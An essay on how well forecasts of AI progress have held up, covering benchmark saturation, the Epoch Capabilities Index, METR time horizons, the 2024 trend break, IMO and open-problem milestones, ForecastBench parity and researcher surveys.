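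This was a large error for a forecast at any horizon, but the measurement was also very coarse because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best models when the panel was asked had each solved one. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points. The question also resolves on the best score any model has achieved, even if later sets of problems prove harder, and this favours lucky results. If ten models each had a 20% chance of solving any given problem, there would be an 83% chance that at least one scored 33% or more. Luck of this sort might explain a score of 33%, but it is much less likely to explain 53%.

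Benchmark scores are not always predictable even one year ahead, since the one-year forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro failed within weeks. It is also hard to separate the effect of how far ahead people were forecasting from the effect of who was forecasting. The AI Digest respondents expected unusually fast progress, whereas the LEAP experts had more moderate views, and nobody has yet asked the same people to forecast the same benchmarks at several horizons and scored the results.

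### One model, several scores

A question about "the best score" is ambiguous because a model can have several scores on the same benchmark. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI reported 32% for its model o3-mini when Epoch AI reported 11%. That 21-point gap is larger than the rise in the best FrontierMath score during 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's figures might be higher than Epoch AI's because OpenAI may have used better supporting software, given the model more computation for each problem, or tested it on a different selection of problems (one set had 180 and the other 290).

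Test conditions also change while a forecast is open. In November 2025, less than two months before the AI Digest survey's deadline, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could produce on FrontierMath tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching the old limit. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. After Epoch AI published its analysis of the survey, it revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the forecast's relative absolute error from 0.15 to 0.26.

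Developers can raise a score by training models on the test, deliberately or by accident. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects that many companies use as training data. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three leading models from different companies, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A forecaster therefore has to predict both how capable models will become and how much of the test will leak into their training data. Faulty tests also lower scores, which can offset the increase from training on the answers and make both errors harder to detect.

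Some results are never published. Epoch AI settled the RE-Bench question using a score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, because nobody had published results for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Forecasts of that benchmark for the end of 2026 could therefore lose their main source of results, even if models kept improving.

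### New benchmarks start near zero

When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one made up of tasks that current models fail. A new benchmark therefore usually starts on the flat part of the curve, where scores are least informative about the speed of progress. Forecasters also get the most questions about benchmarks at this stage, because scores on a saturated benchmark have little room left to rise.

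In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. To solve a problem, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%, and the other four models solved none.

AI systems had already solved several well-known open problems by then, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies announce successes without saying how many problems their models attempted. A fixed list supplies that number, but it doesn't yet show a trend, because four of the five results are 0% and can't be plotted on a log-odds chart, where 0% is minus infinity. A model with a true success rate of 3% would still score 0% on 68 problems about one time in eight. The score could stay near zero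 for years or jump as FrontierMath's did, from 2% to 24% in about a month. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 68 conjectures can ever be settled.

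## Combined capability scales and task length

Most recent benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so forecasting further ahead requires a measure that saturates more slowly. Most forecasters use one of two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

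### How the index combines benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the index. From scores alone, they estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which is high if its tasks are similarly hard.

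Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 2, and the old one has a difficulty of 1. Model A scores 88% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. It scores 12% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model B takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. B should therefore score about 98% on the old benchmark, and a forecaster can compare it with models that took only the old one.

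The slopes and difficulties aren't known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and they set both using WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, where scores are well above 100, and now uses 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

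Combining benchmarks should give a steadier trend than any single benchmark, partly because old and new ones overlap and together form a much longer record. Their individual quirks also tend to average out. The faulty tests that held back scores on SWE-bench Verified affect only one input among dozens, and Epoch AI rescales a benchmark's scores when it knows what share of the tasks is faulty. But flaws that many benchmarks share don't average out. Most benchmarks have tidy tasks with clear answers, and the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

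A single number also leaves out differences between models. Claude models do better on programming than their overall capability predicts and worse on a test that involves images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula still explains 71% of the variation on average.

The calculation uses neither release dates nor training computation, yet the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the line to about 4.4 units by October 2028. They also checked how the method would have done from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, and found that it would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. The result is encouraging because they chose that date as a hard test, but it is only one test over one year.

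### From human completion times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. An AI system then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and software can mark them.

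METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. This α is unrelated to the slope in the previous formula. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

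If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39, which gives a horizon of 26 minutes. The horizon for the same system therefore depends on the success rate the forecaster chooses.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a system works on them, and AI agents usually finish much faster. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

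When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, the best model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the first rate and 10 at the second.

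### Why the growth rate is firmer than the horizons

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. People's times for 29% of the 228 tasks were missing or unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

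These errors affect the trend less. In November 2026, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart shifts without changing its slope. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date when models reach a given horizon by less than five months.

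An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for those tasks would then be too short, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than measured.

Developers could also distort the trend by training for METR's tasks, which would make horizons grow faster than general ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks determined the results in the important range from one to four hours. METR has published descriptions of tasks like these, mostly hacking puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which developers have other reasons to train for.

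### The trend break of 2024

Both scales show progress speeding up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the best models and estimated the bend's date from the data. The bend came in about April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. On METR's scale, the doubling time shortened from about seven months to about four, which is 1.75 times as fast.

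The bend by itself is weak evidence. Ho and colleagues designed their method to raise an alarm when the later slope is at least twice the earlier one, and the 2024 bend fell just short. In their simulations, the alarm usually caught a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also went off in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. Suppose a fifth of all periods contain a real acceleration and the alarm catches every one. Out of 100 periods, it would go off correctly in 20 and falsely in about 30, so most alarms would be false.

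The agreement between the two scales is useful evidence, but weaker than it would be if they were independent. They measure many of the same models, and Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons in its index.

METR's scale may also exaggerate the break. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed its data without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30, and that difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. A modest gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, would require a much larger gain. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and the best model of early 2025 had one of 50 minutes, so the leading models passed through this range at about the time of the apparent break. But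 horizons kept growing quickly after passing 30 minutes.

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the acceleration. Every model that set a new record on the capability scale between October 2024 and the end of the study was a reasoning model. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. A fit with only one sharp bend can easily misplace it by a few months, though some of the acceleration may have had another cause.

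The best evidence that the break was real is that later models did not fall back towards the old line, as they should have if chance had produced it. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, and METR's latest doubling time is slightly shorter than four months. The faster growth has also continued despite a reasonable argument that it would be temporary, which was that developers had started from very little reinforcement learning and so could increase it much faster than total computation only for a while.

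### What the two slopes predicted for 2026

In the table, the index forecasts start from the score of OpenAI's o3, and the horizon forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5. For the index, the old rate is half the recent rate of 14 points a year. For the horizon, the old doubling time is seven months and the new one is four.

| Quantity | Starting value | Old rate | New rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
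| Best ECI score, November 2026 | 149 in April 2025 | 160 | 171 | 174 |
| 50% horizon, February 2026 | 5 hours in November 2025 | 6.4 hours | 7.7 hours | about 12 hours |
| 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 5 hours in November 2025 | 18 hours | 48 hours | not yet known |

On the index, the new slope was clearly better, with a relative absolute error of 0.12 compared with 0.56 for the old one. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

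Forecasters had more trouble with the time horizon. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she added some because the recent trend might be faster. Her median was still much closer to the long-run trend than to the recent one. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which the long-run trend would not have reached until August. Cotra decided that she had been much too cautious. However, the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show which trend was right.

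The LEAP expert panel erred in the same direction. Todd reports that most panellists expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 12 hours at the end of the year, four times the forecast.

The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as its underlying model predicted and 0.66 times as fast as its published curve predicted. Forecasts close to the old trend were therefore too low, while forecasts of continual acceleration were about right or too high.

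### A possible second break, and a possible slowdown

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress may have sped up again. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well that evidence supports the conclusion.

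The public index shows much less acceleration. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year until October 2025 and by 28 a year after that, it would have reached about 186 by November 2026 instead of 174. The two results are compatible if Anthropic's gain came partly from catching up, or if its best models were still unreleased. A forecaster who switches to the doubled rate now would be relying heavily on one year of data from one company.

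Growth could also slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argued that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would too. They tested part of the argument on two families of open models whose members differ mainly in size, and found that ten times as much training computation multiplied the horizon by about 2.8.

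They then replaced the past growth of computing power with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. This moved the date at which systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the delay at 80% was seven years. They assumed that AI systems would not speed up research enough to make up for scarcer computing power, but METR thinks such a speedup has begun at Anthropic. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends more on that assumption than on whether the doubling time is 3.6 or four months.

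### Extrapolated horizons and real work

A forecaster could get the scale right and still be wrong about what AI systems can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the 80% horizons implied by models' ECI scores with the horizons observed in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. The implied horizon was 33 times as long as the observed one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. For AI 2027's original forecast, the ratios were 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

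Another of Naam's comparisons uses the best model available on 1 September, with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons in real work of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour estimate looks too high. If the 80% horizon was about three hours in April and doubled every four months, it would have been six or seven hours by September. The ratio for OpenAI would then be between 30 and 35, close to Naam's lower figure.

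OpenAI's documents support the claim of a large gap, but also show that its size depends on the success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) for the finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range on their own. The 50% horizon was therefore probably between two and three hours, more than ten times Naam's 12-minute horizon at 80% success. If the 50% horizon on METR's tasks doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach about 40 hours by September. The gap at 50% success would then be closer to 16-fold than 133-fold.

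Agents' success also depends heavily on the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the software that runs finished models. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over both types of work.

An earlier OpenAI document, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The measured horizon therefore depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help, which models don't get on METR's tests, count as successes.

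### The replies to Naam

Naam acknowledges the objection that some real requests are impossible. Suppose that 15% would fail no matter who attempted them, because the idea is wrong or essential information is missing. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of all requests. With the β of 0.6 used earlier, this cuts the 80% horizon by a factor of 5 but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Impossible requests would help explain why the gap is so much wider at 80%, though they probably can't account for a factor of 33 by themselves.

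Critics also questioned the conversion from ECI scores to horizons. Ho and colleagues proposed the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 it gives 3 hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes. But small errors in C grow quickly. An error of 0.3 units, about half a year of progress, changes the answer threefold, and models with horizons of many hours lie beyond the data that Ho and colleagues used.

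Others suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's results with the best model from anyone, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with the horizon expected of its own models.

A more basic difficulty is that the two measurements define an hour differently. METR counts the time a skilled person would need if they had never seen the project, and expects someone familiar with the work to be faster. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task. If a task takes a newcomer two hours and a researcher who knows the project 30 minutes, it counts as four times as long on METR's scale as it would by the researcher's time, even if the agent performs identically.

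Naam also found that the time horizon of OpenAI's agents at work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This may be partly because researchers, as OpenAI reports, gave agents harder and more open-ended work over time, which would hold down the success rate for tasks of a given length even as the agents improved. METR, by contrast, gives each model the same tasks.

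A 20-hour horizon still does not mean that an agent can reliably do 20 hours of a professional's work, and METR had warned against reading it that way. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and it found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Its November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

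### Whether the units mean anything

The index has no natural unit. Its formula fits the scores equally well if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope halved, so a score of 3 has meaning only in relation to other models. The time horizon was meant to solve this by using hours, a familiar unit, but Nguyen and Fithian's results mean that a tenfold increase in the time horizon is a small step at one point on the scale and a large one at another.

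The same models are improving linearly on the capability scale and exponentially on the task-length scale. A steady gain of 0.55 capability units a year converts into a horizon that grows 7.6-fold every year. A chart's shape therefore can't by itself show whether AI progress is "exponential".

Converting a forecast from one scale to the other adds further errors. Ho and colleagues equate their forecast of 4.4 units in October 2028 with a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30), but their published formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. They also suggest describing progress in terms of familiar models, which makes the forecast equivalent to three more jumps like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. This is easier to picture but, as they admit, doesn't show which tasks such a system could do.

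## Dates at which particular capabilities arrive

A capability scale gives a rough idea of how strong the best AI systems will be in two years, but not of which tasks they will be able to perform. To forecast when AI will be able to perform a particular task, a forecaster also has to know how much capability the task requires. Forecasters often have to guess this, and a bad guess can make the forecast less accurate than a bad estimate of the trend would.

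### From a level to a date

If capability rises at a steady rate, the date follows from simple arithmetic:

Years until the feat = (level required − current level) ÷ yearly progress

A mistake about either level therefore moves the date by

Error in the date ≈ error in the level ÷ yearly progress

Suppose the best system scores 150 on some scale and a capability requires 171. At 14 points a year, the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the capability is a year and a half away. A forecaster who mistakenly thinks it requires 185 will expect it a year too late. If progress is only 7 points a year, the same mistake makes the forecast two years too late.

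| Yearly progress | Wait if the feat requires 171 | Wait if the feat requires 185 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 points | 3 years | 5 years |

A forecaster who only had to predict the score two years from now would need just the rate. The prediction would be 178 at the faster rate and 164 at the slower one.

Fast progress makes it easier to forecast when a capability will arrive, though harder to forecast how capable AI will be on a given date. Suppose a forecaster believes that a feat is equivalent to a 10-hour task on METR's time-horizon scale, when it is really equivalent to a 100-hour task. The forecast will be about 23 months too early if horizons double every seven months, but only about 13 months too early if they double every four months.

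The formula assumes that the required level stays fixed, but a new technique can lower it suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Models became much better at this when prompted to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew larger. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The date also depends on when someone attempts the feat and publishes the result, and a forecasting question's rules may exclude the first system that succeeds.

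### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high-school students. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each, and the score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored high enough for a gold medal.

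According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given this outcome a 2.3% probability, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Both groups had given higher probabilities to each of the tournament's three benchmark results.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, had also forecast whether an AI system would win gold at any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). They scored their forecasts in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the outcome. A system did win gold, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(16 ÷ 8), or 1 bit. If none had, Christiano would have gained log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit.

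One bit is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster, especially since both of them thought gold unlikely. Christiano said at the time that they had "~no trend to extrapolate". He based his estimate on past contests instead, and raised it after finding that four complete solutions were sometimes enough for gold. He also guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%.

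Google's AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, which gave forecasters more evidence about when an AI would win gold. In October 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, almost two years away, with half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. By early July 2025, days before that year's contest, the median had moved only to 21 June 2026, according to the list of related questions on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

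A similar Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, covered language models that anyone could use. In December 2024 its median was November 2025, though only 15 people had contributed, and by early July the median had moved to January 2026. Neither question can be scored against the July result, since the winning systems were neither open source nor publicly available. A Metaculus question about the equivalent programming contest, the informatics olympiad, is a cleaner test. The median on *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) was 28 November 2025, and the question resolved as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier.

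Secrecy made the mathematics result harder to forecast. In the week before the announcement, one prediction market's odds reportedly fell from about 50% to 26%, apparently because no company had said it was trying.

The exact year also involved some luck. The cutoff for gold in 2025 was 35 points, exactly the score for five complete solutions, so a system that lost one point on those five would have got silver. Christiano's bet required the AI to exist before the contest and ended with the 2025 olympiad, so a small shortfall in ability could have reversed the outcome of the bet.

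The conditions of the attempt also mattered. ByteDance's system solved four problems, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that it needed days and that people had to rewrite the questions in a form it could handle. Models had meanwhile been improving more steadily than the medals suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, could solve one medium-difficulty problem and earn much of the credit on two easier ones when the best of its four attempts was counted. A year later several systems scored a perfect 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

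After the result, the LessWrong post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued that METR's trend had pointed to it. OpenAI's o3 could complete 20-minute tasks with 80% reliability. It had been out for three months, and the post assumed that companies' internal models were another six months ahead. If horizons in mathematics doubled every three months, nine months of progress would raise the horizon from 20 minutes to 160, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem.

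The result of this calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. With METR's doubling time of four months, the horizon reaches 95 minutes, which is barely enough. With the older doubling time of seven months it reaches 49, and without the assumed six-month lead it reaches only 40 even at the fastest rate. A commenter started from a Google system that had scored about 50% on the US olympiad in May. Reaching 80% would take about six months on the same trend, which ruled out a gold in July. The contributor had also assumed that an olympiad problem is as hard for AI as a programming task of the same length, which nobody had established. Still, all these versions put gold within about a year of when it happened, so even a badly chosen extrapolation would have been more useful than the tournament's 2.3%.

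### Famous open problems

The olympiad's problems all have known solutions of about a page. Forecasters expected research mathematics to take AI far longer, which led to some of the largest forecasting errors on record. Grace's surveys asked AI researchers when AI would prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, and when it would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 survey's estimates as 22 and 27 years, respectively. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents, the median forecast for solving a famous problem was about 2054.

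| Survey | Median date for publishable theorems | Median date for a famous open problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2066 | n/a |
| 2022 | 2037 | n/a |
| 2023 | 2045 | 2050 |
| 2024 | n/a | about 2054 |

AI did both by 2026. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The community that maintains Lean, the proof-checking language, certified the proof the next day. The 2024 respondents had answered less than two years earlier, and their median forecast was about 28 years too late. That median was also four years later than the one in the previous survey.

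The LEAP panel did better, though its question was easier. Between August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert said 60% by 2040, as Murphy and colleagues report, and 20% by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. If the chance was the same every year, 20% by the end of 2030 implies about 9% by the end of 2027, which is higher than even Todd's 7% for that date.

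The same proof could count for one such question but not for another, depending on the wording. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, which easily qualifies as substantial assistance from AI. But a Metaculus question required an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication, so the same proof might not settle it. Even a fully automatic proof could take years to settle it because of the publication requirement.

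Todd gives two reasons for his low estimate, one for each part of the formula. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, which is an error about the rate of progress. He also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which is an error about the level required.

Nobody had a good way to measure that gap. In a discussion under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post from soon after the release of GPT-4, one commenter rated the difficulty of ordinary school mathematics at 1, olympiad problems at 100, typical research at 10,000 and the hardest research at 1,000,000. The commenter placed GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10. Another tenfold step would bring GPT-5 to olympiad level, which "feels uncomfortable to me", the commenter wrote. This was almost exactly right, since the gold medals came a few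 weeks before GPT-5's release. But the same reasoning implied that the hardest research problems would require GPT-9, and AI began solving them when OpenAI had only reached GPT-6.

Someone else in the discussion estimated that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as olympiad problems, which is 6.6 to 10 doublings of the time horizon. At four months per doubling, counting from the gold medals of July 2025, AI would have solved them between late 2027 and late 2028. That forecast would have been one to two years too late, a much smaller error than the survey's. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because nobody published that forecast and METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks. But the calculation needed only numbers that were available in 2025, and it would have given the LEAP panel a reason to assign a probability above 20% to a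 solution by 2030.

A few people expected fast progress. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Several participants in the discussion about the $500 bet had argued that because a computer can check a formal proof, an AI system can practise on any number of problems and get reliable feedback without human teachers. They added that such a system might be excellent at mathematics and poor at most other work. Their argument still looks sound and was right about the direction, but it didn't include a date.

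One correct prediction is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because many people make bold predictions and readers remember the ones that came true. *2025 in AI predictions* also lists failures. One forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%.

### A threshold on a measured curve

The date a capability will arrive is much easier to forecast when the threshold is on the same scale as the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on yes-or-no questions about future events. Superforecasters answered some of these questions in 2024, so their accuracy is a fixed target.

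*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The best models had been improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, models would close the gap of 0.020 in 1.25 years, which is May 2026 counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues instead extended a straight line through the scores of all the leading models. GPT-4.5 had done better than the line, so this gave a later date for matching superforecasters, November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

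In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters, though this finding depends on the superforecasters' answers from 2024. The straight-line forecast therefore put parity about four months too late. At an improvement of 0.016 a year, that is an error of 0.005 in the Brier score. The institute had contrasted its own forecast with those of the statistician Nate Silver, who expected parity in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it in one to two and was much closer than Silver.

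The institute also made a forecast for each of the benchmark's two kinds of question: those that software generates from data series such as inflation figures, and those that come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

| Questions | Forecast date of parity | Reported date |
|---|---|---|
| From data series | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| From prediction markets | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Both kinds together | November 2026 | July 2026 |

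The combined date is later than both of the others, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question, o3 on data series and GPT-4.5 on markets, and parity overall requires one system to be good at both. The market forecast was the least trustworthy because models could see the market's own probability in their instructions, and some copied it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, so its score measured the market's accuracy more than its own.

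Cassi AI's system, which came top in July 2026, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The models behind the October trend mostly worked from simple instructions without access to news. Some of the four months may therefore reflect better use of models, which the trend line left out, rather than faster progress in the models themselves.

### Milestones in the researcher surveys

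Most feats have no such curve, but Grace has surveyed researchers about when they expect them, and the early surveys are old enough to check. In 2016, 352 researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events up to early 2023 and judged the survey "just right". Six dates were too early and six too late, and only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did.

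As in the AI Progress tournament, forecasts that were too early on some subjects offset forecasts that were too late on others. By Alexander's grading, the early ones included forecasts that AI would beat the best human players at the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds by 2020, fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022. AI had done none of these by early 2023. But it wrote simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and by 2022 it could answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, four years earlier than forecast. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes the same pattern, with slower progress than expected in games and robotics and faster progress in language and programming.

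Many of the dates also look like round numbers of years from the survey. Of the 32 medians in 2016, 15 were exactly 2026, ten years ahead. When Grace repeated the questions in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly 2027, five years ahead. Respondents seem to have sorted tasks into a few broad groups, such as "soon" and "in a decade", more than they estimated a date for each. As in the 2023 survey, answers depended on the form of the question. Researchers said 2020 when asked when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images of unfamiliar objects, but they also said 50% when asked for the chance that it would do so by 2026.

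Alexander suggests that such answers express how hard a task sounds, and that researchers give about the same number of years whenever they are asked. If they always place a moderately hard task six years away, and it happens in 2023, their 2016 forecast will look accurate and their 2022 forecast will look much too late. The data partly fit this explanation. The typical median date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would have moved six years if researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had perfect foresight.

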